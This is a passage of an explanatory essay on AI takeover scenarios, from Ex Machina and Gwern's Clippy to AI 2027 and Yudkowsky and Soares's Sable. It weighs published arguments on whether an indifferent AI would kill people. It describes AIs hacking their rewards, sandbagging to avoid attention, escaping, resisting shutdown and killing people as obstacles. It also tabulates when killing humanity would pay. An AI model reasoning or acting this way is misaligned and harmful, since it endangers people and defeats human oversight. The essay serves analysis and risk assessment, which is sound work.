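But audiences tend to look for a motive when a story doesn't supply one, as in the argument over Ava's smile. Adams eventually supplied one himself, in a later book which reveals that the Earth wasn't destroyed just because it was in the way. A group of psychiatrists arranged the demolition because the Earth was about to produce the ultimate question of life, which would have put them out of work.

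### Are stories evidence?

Yudkowsky objected to this use of fiction in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when the subject of advanced AI came up, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. Writers invent their cases and select them to make good stories, so the cases are not a representative sample of anything. This is a problem even for someone who knows the story is made up, if the story determines which possibilities they consider.

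*Ex Machina* shows how fiction favors deadly escapes. An indifferent AI does not prefer a deadly plan to an equally good harmless one, but a screenwriter who needs a frightening ending will choose the deadly one. In the film, Ava escapes and leaves Caleb locked inside. An ending in which she left the doors open and he waited for another helicopter would attract few viewers.

The plot also depends on Ava having a single body that must leave the house. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Ex Machina* criticises the film's "archaic insistence that AIs are standalone entities, just like folk but faster". A program that could copy itself over a network might get out without going through a door. It could still hurt people, but probably not by locking them in a room, as Ava does.

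All this counts against using the film to estimate how often escaping AIs would harm bystanders, but the film can still help show what is possible. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nobody could leave a helpful companion to die without hating him. If we can follow Ava from her wish to leave to Caleb's locked door without needing hatred at any step, then the inference from indifference to harm is at least coherent. How likely such harm is depends on what real systems want and can do, which Garland didn't need to know to write the story.

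A story used as a counterexample still needs checking, because a skilled writer can make an impossible plot convincing, as many have done with time travel. The Vogons are a better counterexample than Ava, who may have distrusted or resented Caleb. Their plan requires only that a planet be in the way of their route, and human road builders have long destroyed anthills for much the same reason. Foot's oil merchants provide a counterexample without science fiction. People who write takeover scenarios as forecasts or warnings need more than coherence, because they are asking readers to believe that something like the story could really happen.

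## Deaths in written AI takeover scenarios

In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their developers' intentions. Three written takeover scenarios are especially well known. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story by Gwern, a pseudonymous technology writer. *AI 2027* (2025) is a narrative forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. The third is Part II of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). All or nearly all of humanity dies in each scenario, and although none of the AIs hates anybody, the deaths are rarely side effects.

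### Clippy

Gwern's story begins with an experimental program called HQU, which a researcher trains overnight to earn high rewards on a huge range of tasks. The rewards are numbers calculated by another piece of software. HQU realises that it would score best by taking control of that software and setting the numbers itself. It knows that people would call this cheating, but it "just doesn't care".

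In Gwern's scenario, HQU gets the idea of taking over the world from an old web page in its training data about an evil AI called Clippy, whose situation closely matches HQU's. HQU gives a tiny probability to being Clippy, starts to act slightly more as Clippy would, and then counts those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy. Heylighen argues that a model trained on human writing picks up human values. The same kind of learning has the opposite result in Gwern's scenario, because people have also written a lot about murderous machines.

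Controlling the rewards isn't enough, because somebody could still switch off the computers. The program, which now regards itself as Clippy, therefore aims to make sure the computers "can never be damaged or interrupted".

Once it has escaped, Clippy has to decide how fast to move. It would do better to hide for years if nobody has noticed, but hiding would give anyone who has noticed time to destroy its only copy. It can't be certain, so it hurries. In fact, the researcher is asleep and nobody is looking for it, and Gwern calls hurrying the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes. In its hurry, Clippy takes over other people's computers, ruins the reputations of researchers who might investigate, and provokes a shutdown of much of the internet that causes a global recession.

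Gwern describes the deaths so indirectly that a reader could miss them. About a week after the escape, the AI, Clippy, has become much more capable but still finds the real world too complicated to predict, so it looks for ways to simplify the world. Gwern writes that people are "especially simple" once tiny self-copying machines have taken them apart. He doesn't say who dies first or how many die, but within a month Clippy's computers are safe from everyone on Earth.

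Clippy does not need people for its plan, and they could interfere with it if they were left alive and free to act. It therefore kills them to remove an obstacle. The tiny machines may also use human bodies as material, but nothing in the story suggests that Clippy is short of it.

Gwern also makes fun of the objection that a program can't really want anything. The narrator concedes at length that Clippy only "fake-plans" and "fake-thinks", then adds in brackets, "The deaths, however, are real."

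### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy in their scenario, running about 25 tabletop exercises and taking comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its model Agent-4 is working against it, but keeps using the model because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

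Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, it cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart later agree to hand over to a joint system, Consensus-1, which serves them both.

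In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre because it can get more by staying. OpenBrain is about to let it design the next model. People gradually remove the AI's containment themselves because the AI is useful.

By December 2027 Agent-5 might manage a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, it waits because it would lose only a sliver of the universe by starting to colonise space a few years late, but could lose everything in a failed coup. Clippy hurried because it feared that people had already noticed it, whereas Agent-5 can wait because it knows that people trust it.

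The AI waits for more than two years, while AIs direct the building of factories and robots, cure most diseases and end poverty. Most people conclude that the AIs are safe. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into inhabited areas and builds around the people there for about three months. Then it finds them "too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

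"Impediment" could mean that people take up space or that they might interfere. Consensus-1 kills people as a separate step and then hunts down the survivors, which Foot's tram driver had no reason to do. If it had only built over their farms and left them to starve, their deaths would have been a side effect, like those of Hawking's ants. A submarine crew isn't living on land that anyone wants for solar panels, so Consensus-1 must be killing them as obstacles, because of what they might do later.

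People could probably do little against Consensus-1. It has captured the governments and the media, it has no rival, and everyone knows it could overpower them. The scenario makes people so weak by this point that killing them gains the AI very little.

Robots also scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival", and another footnote contains the joke that "arguably" only a few people died. Nothing in the scenario suggests that Consensus-1 killed people to get the scans, so the scans don't make the deaths a means to an end.

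### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic tests a new model, Sable, on a large set of mathematical problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when their book came out. Sable could solve it but doesn't, because that would "earn Sable more attention than it wants". AI in Context quotes this passage in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document about a video retelling.

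Nobody told Sable, the AI in the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to want anything beyond answers. According to the book's website, the story is meant to illustrate how an AI is likely to end up with "weird and unintended preferences". In SuperSummary's study guide to the book, these include tendencies to seek knowledge and to use resources efficiently, which Sable acquired in training.

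Sable escapes and spends several months quietly gathering money, computers and human helpers. It then starts to worry about other AIs. It sabotages rival companies, but it can't reach some military laboratories. It wants to weaken human control without wrecking the power stations and factories it still needs, so it causes an epidemic in which it can choose whom to save. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers.

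The researchers could have built a rival, so their deaths remove an obstacle. Most of the other victims are no threat to Sable, but their illness is useful to it. To find treatments, the world gives all its AI chips to a smaller version of Sable that Galvanic had released to the public. The illness also causes a shortage of workers, which ends all resistance to replacing people with robots. If Sable is counting on these results, it is using the victims as a means to them.

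The rest of humanity dies later. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs human technology. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people on purpose. They accept that people might instead die as a side effect of its engineering projects, which heat the planet, destroy crops and block the sunlight.

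### Deaths described as byproducts

| AI and scenario | Goal | First deaths | Stated reason | Kind of harm | Does it still need people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy (Gwern's story) | The highest possible reward, on computers that nobody can interrupt | People in general, within about a month of its escape | People make the world too complicated | Obstacle removal | Apparently not, as it is making its own hardware |
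| Consensus-1 (*AI 2027*) | To serve AIs that want research, knowledge and influence | Almost everyone, in mid-2030 | People are an impediment to its expansion | Obstacle removal | No |
| Sable (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Unintended preferences, including for knowledge and efficiency | A tenth of humanity, within six months of an outbreak | To weaken human control and rival AI projects | Obstacle removal, and probably also a means | Yes |

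In all three scenarios, the first deaths help the AI's plan. Of these deaths and the final extinction in Sable's story, only the extinction might be a side effect, and only in the version that the authors consider less likely.

Retellings of these stories often make the deaths sound more accidental than they are. SuperSummary's commentary describes the extinction in Sable's story as "a side effect of planetary engineering", although its own plot summary includes a planned epidemic and a probable deliberate killing. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the AIs in the race ending kill everyone "to make room for more solar panels and datacentres". That description makes the deaths sound incidental, like those of the ants in Hawking's valley, and leaves out the hunt for survivors.

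True side effects come so late in these stories because killing everyone by accident takes a project large enough to heat the oceans or dim the sun, and an AI can't start one until people have lost the power to stop it. If a writer wants many people to die before then, the AI must have something to gain from their deaths.

### Who would keep the power on?

An AI that killed everyone might not last long itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raised this objection in reply to an essay in which Yudkowsky imagined everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The AI would probably lose such a conflict too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a global supply chain with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who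 learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

AI Impacts accepts that a very intelligent AI might work all this out for itself, but an AI that had never tried would be risking its whole future on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn the jobs. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the right people to keep working, but there are a great many of them, all over the world.

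A final reply is that the AI may not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI with no long-term goals also has much less reason to kill everyone. It might still kill everyone and itself, but this would no longer be a sensible step towards power.

A commenter on the post complains that it never considers how the AI could solve the problem, and so overlooks partial solutions. Some do seem to exist. For example, an AI wouldn't need a working chip factory on the first day if it had several years' worth of chips and was confident it could build a factory in that time.

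In a January 2026 essay, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She writes that AIs would have to reach this point before killing everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". She thinks they will more likely than not reach it within ten years, but warns that they could take over the world earlier and keep relying on people for physical work.

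In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen. Lee has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread slowly even after the technology worked. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs in the skills this work requires, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

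### When killing everyone would pay

The dependence objection is also a problem for obstacle removal as an explanation. The invented numbers below are an indifferent AI's chances of lasting success at three stages of a takeover.

| Stage | If it kills everyone | If it lets people live | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs people, and they might stop it | 0.300 | 0.950 | Let them live |
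| It has enough robots, and people might still stop it | 0.990 | 0.950 | Kill them |
| It has enough robots, and people are almost powerless | 0.999 | 0.998 | Kill them, for a gain of 0.001 |

The AI has a strong reason to kill everyone only at the second stage, when people are still dangerous to it but it no longer needs them. At the first stage it still needs them, and by the third they are hardly dangerous. There may be no second stage, since an AI that controls enough robots to replace humanity has probably also become very hard to stop.

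Consensus-1 appears to be at the third stage. An AI with a care weight of zero would kill eight billion people to gain 0.001 of its goal, but it would spare them if it weighted each death at more than about one eight-trillionth of that goal. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore requires an AI whose care for people is almost exactly zero, which is what they describe.

The second stage would last longer if a rival AI were possible, because people who can't fight an AI themselves might still be able to build another AI that can. This is why Sable acts when it does, and it seems a better reason than any Consensus-1 has.

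### How the scenarios answer the objection

Gwern's answer is the least detailed. By the time people start to die, Gwern's AI, Clippy, has begun to manufacture hardware "tailored to its own needs", and its tiny machines can copy themselves. Gwern doesn't explain who runs the power stations and mines in the meantime. Cotra thinks AIs might skip ordinary robots and develop microscopic machines, perhaps partly biological ones. Lee also thinks such machines are possible, but that they could take decades to develop, whereas Clippy has about a week.

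In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people only "once a sufficient number of robots have been built", according to the summary on the scenario's website. At first the robot economy depends heavily on trade with people, and human workers build the factories while an AI instructs them through phones and smart glasses. By the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month. If that rate then doubled every year, they would make about 32 million more by the middle of 2030.

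That is at least a sensible order of magnitude. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, although Consensus-1 runs a far larger economy than today's systems do. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the speed by pointing out that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that countries converted whole industries during the Second World War.

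Lee would probably object to the quality of the robots more than to their number. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, so a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is a poor substitute. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. *AI 2027* allows about two years, but it has a superintelligence in charge of the work, which Lee's examples don't include.

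The AI Sable starts killing people while it still depends on them, but it chooses whom to save, and robots take over jobs as the workers die. It therefore avoids killing everyone at once, which AI Impacts argued would be a mistake. It still takes a risk, because the death of a few engineers whose skills nobody had recorded might stop a chip factory.

Sable's approach also shows that an AI's dependence on people gives any one person little protection. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers can still do without several billion other people. The cleaner in the locked building probably isn't essential to the chip supply. The protection would shrink further as AIs needed fewer workers. Cotra points out that once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

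### Criticism and revised dates

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the killing is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes it, because the scenario gives only one side "AI superpowers". If people had advanced defences too, many more might survive.

This would matter even if the defences were imperfect. At the third stage in the table, killing everyone gains the AI only 0.001, so a 0.2% chance that the attack would fail and lead to the AI's destruction would be enough to deter even an indifferent AI.

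Buterin also wants individuals to have their own loyal AIs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Even if someone did in 2028, he said, it would probably be too late, and Agent-5 might sabotage the work. This is a fair defence of the scenario as written, but it means the deaths depend on a general failure to make AIs trustworthy as well as on one AI's indifference.

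A review in Lawfare similarly calls Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis unproven, partly because they don't settle whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable's story "isn't a prediction", and that any detailed path becomes very unlikely as the choices add up. They are confident only about the ending, because they think many paths lead to it. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say that they chose an especially slow path, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost immediately.

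A different path would change the reason for the deaths. If Sable had become superintelligent at once, it would not have needed an epidemic that spared useful workers. Its victims might all have died as a side effect, or because they could have built a rival. Even if the ending is as predictable as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the story is much weaker evidence about why an AI would kill people or what might stop it.

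Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their forecast dates several times. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. After newspapers reported in January 2026 that they had pushed back their predicted date for the end of humanity, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

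The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's estimates were slightly earlier still (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

These forecasts are mostly about software, but the killing in the race ending depends on robots. If Lee is right that robots will improve slowly, an AI like Consensus-1 might have to keep people alive for decades after it no longer needed human programmers.

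## Would an indifferent AI in power leave people alive?

Once an AI no longer needs people and they can't switch it off, it has very little to gain by killing them. Whether an indifferent AI would let anyone live may therefore depend on gains or losses that would be trivial in almost any other decision.

### Soares's argument

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would have reasons to kill everyone even though space is full of matter and energy that nobody is using. He wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for people who expect such an AI to ignore them because it could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone.

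Living things contain energy, and an AI could burn forests, animals and people as fuel. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. All life on Earth would then be worth about ten days of the planet's sunlight, and Earth catches less than a billionth of the light the Sun gives off. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would gather as much energy in under a thousandth of a second. Soares answers that a completely indifferent AI could use both sources, and would burn the living world as well if this released more energy than it used up. The early boost might also let its spacecraft reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

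An AI could also kill people by enclosing the Sun, as in the earlier example, or by taking it apart. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, which makes it an obvious source of material and power for computers.

Soares also expects the AI to worry, as Sable does, that people will build a rival, and to find it easier to kill people than to monitor them closely enough to prevent this.

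An older version of the story may come from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, without any such catastrophe. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several automatic proof-checkers.

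The task in Minsky's example would therefore take less computing than he thought. The main idea still holds, because an AI whose goal was to be as sure as possible of its answer could always build another computer and check the proof again, though an AI whose goal was only a proof good enough for mathematicians could stop once it had one.

Soares's argument assumes that an AI is completely indifferent to people and doesn't show that any AI would be. Readers missed this so often that Soares added a clarification to the top of the essay and acknowledged in the comments, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the case for expecting everyone to die also needs an argument that AIs won't care.

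### Cows, horses and ants

An indifferent AI might keep people alive only while they were useful to it, much as people keep cows without caring much about them. Soares argues that we keep cows because we don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. Similarly, an AI might trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

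Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already examined another animal comparison, the remark that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with us because "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) argues that ants have a lot to offer. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace estimates from the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass that this many ants could carry off 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Even at $5 a day, they would be cheaper than a human cleaner. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

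This also weakens Hawking's comparison with the anthill. The engineer can't ask the ants to leave the valley before the water comes, but an AI could ask people to move. As Grace notes, even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. That offer is valuable to an indifferent AI only if people would otherwise slow it down.

Being able to communicate may not be enough, either. One reply to Grace was that people communicate quite well with dogs but don't really trade with them. Lassie's trainer can earn millions from her work and give her only a biscuit. People also bred dogs from wolves to suit themselves, which is a slow version of the rearrangement Soares has in mind. Grace accepts that AIs may eventually do everything people can do, but points out that this need not happen at the same time as they become powerful.

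According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Some people hope that gains from trade would likewise protect humans from an AI, but Yudkowsky objected in a 2024 essay that the law doesn't make trade more profitable than taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their owners sent them to the glue factory when that work was worth less than the hay they ate.

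A critic of that essay replied that taking things has drawbacks too, because people fight back. This gives an AI a good reason to trade only while people can still hurt it. Once the AI has effectively all the power, people's survival depends mainly on whether the AI, or somebody it deals with, wants them alive.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, agreed that a takeover might well kill billions of people and put the chance at about 50%. But he thought Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance was 50% and not 1%, because the essay leaves out how much an AI would gain by killing them. Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

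Most of that gain comes from speed. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would ruin the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano finds this much more plausible than people dying because an AI built a shell around the Sun. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year. Burning the biosphere for fuel would save even less time. A very powerful AI could also protect itself from human resistance with far less than a trillionth of its resources. The researcher Carl Shulman, who largely sided with Christiano, added that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

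The AI would gain so little from killing people that even a tiny preference for or against them would outweigh all of Soares's reasons. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that for things such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods who probably don't exist.

An AI needs to care only a tiny amount about people to spare them. If sparing eight billion people would take a billionth of its goal, the AI will spare them as long as it weights each death at more than about one part in eight quintillion of that goal (8 followed by 18 zeros). It would need to care a million times more to give up the 0.001 in the earlier example of a takeover.

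Christiano therefore thinks that an AI could kill people for resources because it "literally doesn't care at all", but that three other causes are each more likely:

- **War between AIs.** A few days' head start is worth almost nothing to AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them gets the larger share. Christiano considers this the most likely cause.
- **Weakness during a takeover.** A weaker AI may carry out threats to make people back down, or may have no way to be safe from them without killing them.
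- **Other preferences.** An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to wait, or dislike people.

An indifferent AI could kill people for either of the first two reasons, but so could an AI that cared a little about them. In a war or a risky coup, killing people can benefit an AI far more than a billionth of its resources would, so the AI's circumstances explain the killing more than indifference does.

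Soares conceded some of this and admitted not having thought about it much. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because one AI may get so far ahead that any conflict is short. Soares also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But such an AI would probably build an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares doesn't count as leaving us alive.

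Christiano and Soares hardly disagree about the conditional argument. Christiano never claims that an AI that doesn't care about us at all would give up a billionth of its resources for us. They disagree about whether such an AI is likely, and Soares refused to argue about that in the comments. Shulman thought the omission mattered, because many people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Shulman wrote that climate activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will kill everyone, and that the same standard should apply here. Soares denied that the essay was misleading.

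### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to put a number on each step. If an AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to die on average, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, from what Greenblatt calls "pretty low-effort notes", and there are no past takeovers to check them against. They are still useful because they show which assumptions affect the estimates most.

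Greenblatt's definition of death includes altering someone's mind so much that they become a very different person. It also includes copying a person's brain onto a computer, unless the person consents or would be fine with it after thinking it over. Extinction means everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
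| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't | 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Greenblatt thinks that industrial expansion, the rapid building of factories, power plants and computers by AIs after a takeover, would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent that. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that they have a reason and it is enough. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would have a strong reason, meaning they would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it, and therefore lowers the 20% to 15%.

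That makes the chance of protection about 72%. Slightly more than half of the other 28% comes from AIs with no reason to spare anyone, and the rest from AIs whose reasons are too weak. The 28% falls to about 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

We can roughly reproduce the totals from the table. Adding 15%, 5% of the remaining 85%, and 4% gives an extinction risk of about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about 50%. This figure averages very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die.

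In later comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of all people to perhaps 35%, with perhaps a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

### Why a month costs so little

Nearly all the resources an AI could ever use are in other galaxies. If the part of the universe it could reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of those resources. The real calculation is more complicated, but this shows why Greenblatt's estimate is well below a billionth.

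The AI might not need to pause for that whole month. Greenblatt imagines it expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, then moving people into them and continuing to expand. It would slow down where necessary to keep people alive along the way. The delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

An AI that cared only very slightly about people might keep them alive without preserving the planet, housing everyone in shelters while the oceans boiled. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Greenblatt thinks protecting Earth would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. This would take only about a billionth of the AI's resources, but more than the shelters would.

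Caring slightly about people does much less to prevent deaths during the takeover. If killing people raised an AI's chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up, on average, a hundredth of its goal, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people for this reason, and also counts deaths from failed takeover attempts.

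Human coups often kill surprisingly few people. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, critics replied that coup leaders want a living population to rule, while an AI may not. Greenblatt pointed out that governments funded by mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, and questioned how much extra killing would help. An AI that gained something by killing 30% of people might gain nothing more by killing 90%, and could even lose allies it still needed.

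### When slight care is not enough

Greenblatt lists several ways in which an AI might care slightly about people and still let them die. One is that the AI might be impatient. If an AI halved the value it placed on a reward for each year of waiting, a month's delay would reduce that value by almost 6%, which is more than fifty million times a billionth. But such an AI would also have less to gain from a long campaign to seize power, and it might be easier for people to make a deal with.

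Several AIs might be racing each other. If a month's delay meant losing a tenth of everything an AI could otherwise win, that AI would have to care about people a hundred million times as much as it would without competitors to accept the delay. The AIs could solve this by agreeing to wait together, so the danger depends on whether they can trust one another.

An AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. Human organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims would take very few resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs directing a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

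A reader raised a more basic objection, that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and have no particular wish for variety, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise place some value on human survival and still give us nothing, because it could use every galaxy for something it valued more.

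Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare people. An AI willing to give up a ten-millionth of whatever it has would give up as many as 100 galaxies for us, so it spares us. An AI that values our survival as much as half a galaxy also cares about us somewhat, but it would take the galaxy rather than spare us.

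Greenblatt thinks the first kind of care is fairly natural, and that even quite utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Critics suspect that this only shows how badly people handle large numbers, a weakness a superintelligence probably wouldn't share. But someone who refuses to murder a stranger for either a million pounds or a billion may understand the difference between the sums and have a rule against murder. An AI with a rule against killing whoever already lives somewhere would spare us for the same reason. The objection does show that it isn't enough for an AI to care about us a little, and that we would also need to know what kind of care it had.

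### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay similarly argued that the size of the solar system would not protect us. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell around the Sun would lose that share of the Sun's energy if it left a hole to keep Earth lit. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77. The essay's argument was that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it had plenty, as Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it.

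Readers objected that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times the share in question. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the money went to things Arnault cared about. The essay is aimed at the claim that an AI would spare Earth without caring about it at all, and the comparison works against that claim. It doesn't help us work out whether an AI would care. An AI that cared even a little could do a lot for people because it would have so much wealth.

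The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because Arnault can't give $77 to everybody, which would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth with people on it to spare. A critic might answer that many others have an equally good claim, such as whales or the older AI models it had replaced. If the AI gave each of them a planet's worth of sunlight, the total might no longer be small.

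An AI might also want very little sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Greenblatt similarly argues that if even a few of the AIs already in power want to expand quickly, they will, unless the others stop them or reach an agreement with them.

### Caring about the wrong thing

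An AI could care about people in a way they would hate. Soares and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano had said that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want. For example, we enjoy having cows around, but we also care slightly about whether actual cows get what they want.

Soares wasn't convinced. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend the money helping the fish become creatures that understood friendship. The fish might not welcome that change. An AI with the same attitude might improve people until they no longer recognised themselves.

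Christiano answered that most people would drop a plan to help if the creatures strongly objected, and would try something else. Another commenter added that someone unsure how to help could leave the creatures alone. These replies are persuasive about kind people but less reassuring about an AI that is fond of humanity in general, as another reader's example suggests. This reader hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without them.

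A tiny preference could also be cruel, and an AI could satisfy it with just as few resources. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about us in ways that conflict with our wishes, and said he was arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care either way. Greenblatt's estimates of 4% and 8% for a wish to kill or alter people are low partly because an AI that thought about its values would probably end up wanting something less specific than to change the people now alive.

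The argument led Soares to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them. Most readers would hardly consider that good news, but it makes assuming complete indifference a less reliable way to predict what would happen.

### How likely is slight care?

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long series of accidents in our evolution, such as our ancestors' need to exchange favours and their tendency to live near their allies. An AI's training includes none of this history. Christiano counters that if ten separate accidents each made humans kinder, kindness can evidently arise in many ways, and other minds will have accidents of their own. For AIs, these include learning to imitate mostly kind people, as in Heylighen's argument, and being rewarded for at least appearing kind. Christiano thought one could argue that the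 chance of an AI caring slightly about people was 50% or somewhat lower, but not that it was nearly zero.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%, partly because a takeover is itself a bad sign. If training had given an AI real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have seized power from them. This is a strong argument against expecting the AI to care a great deal about people, but a weaker one against expecting it to care slightly, because an AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for them would still have every reason to take over.

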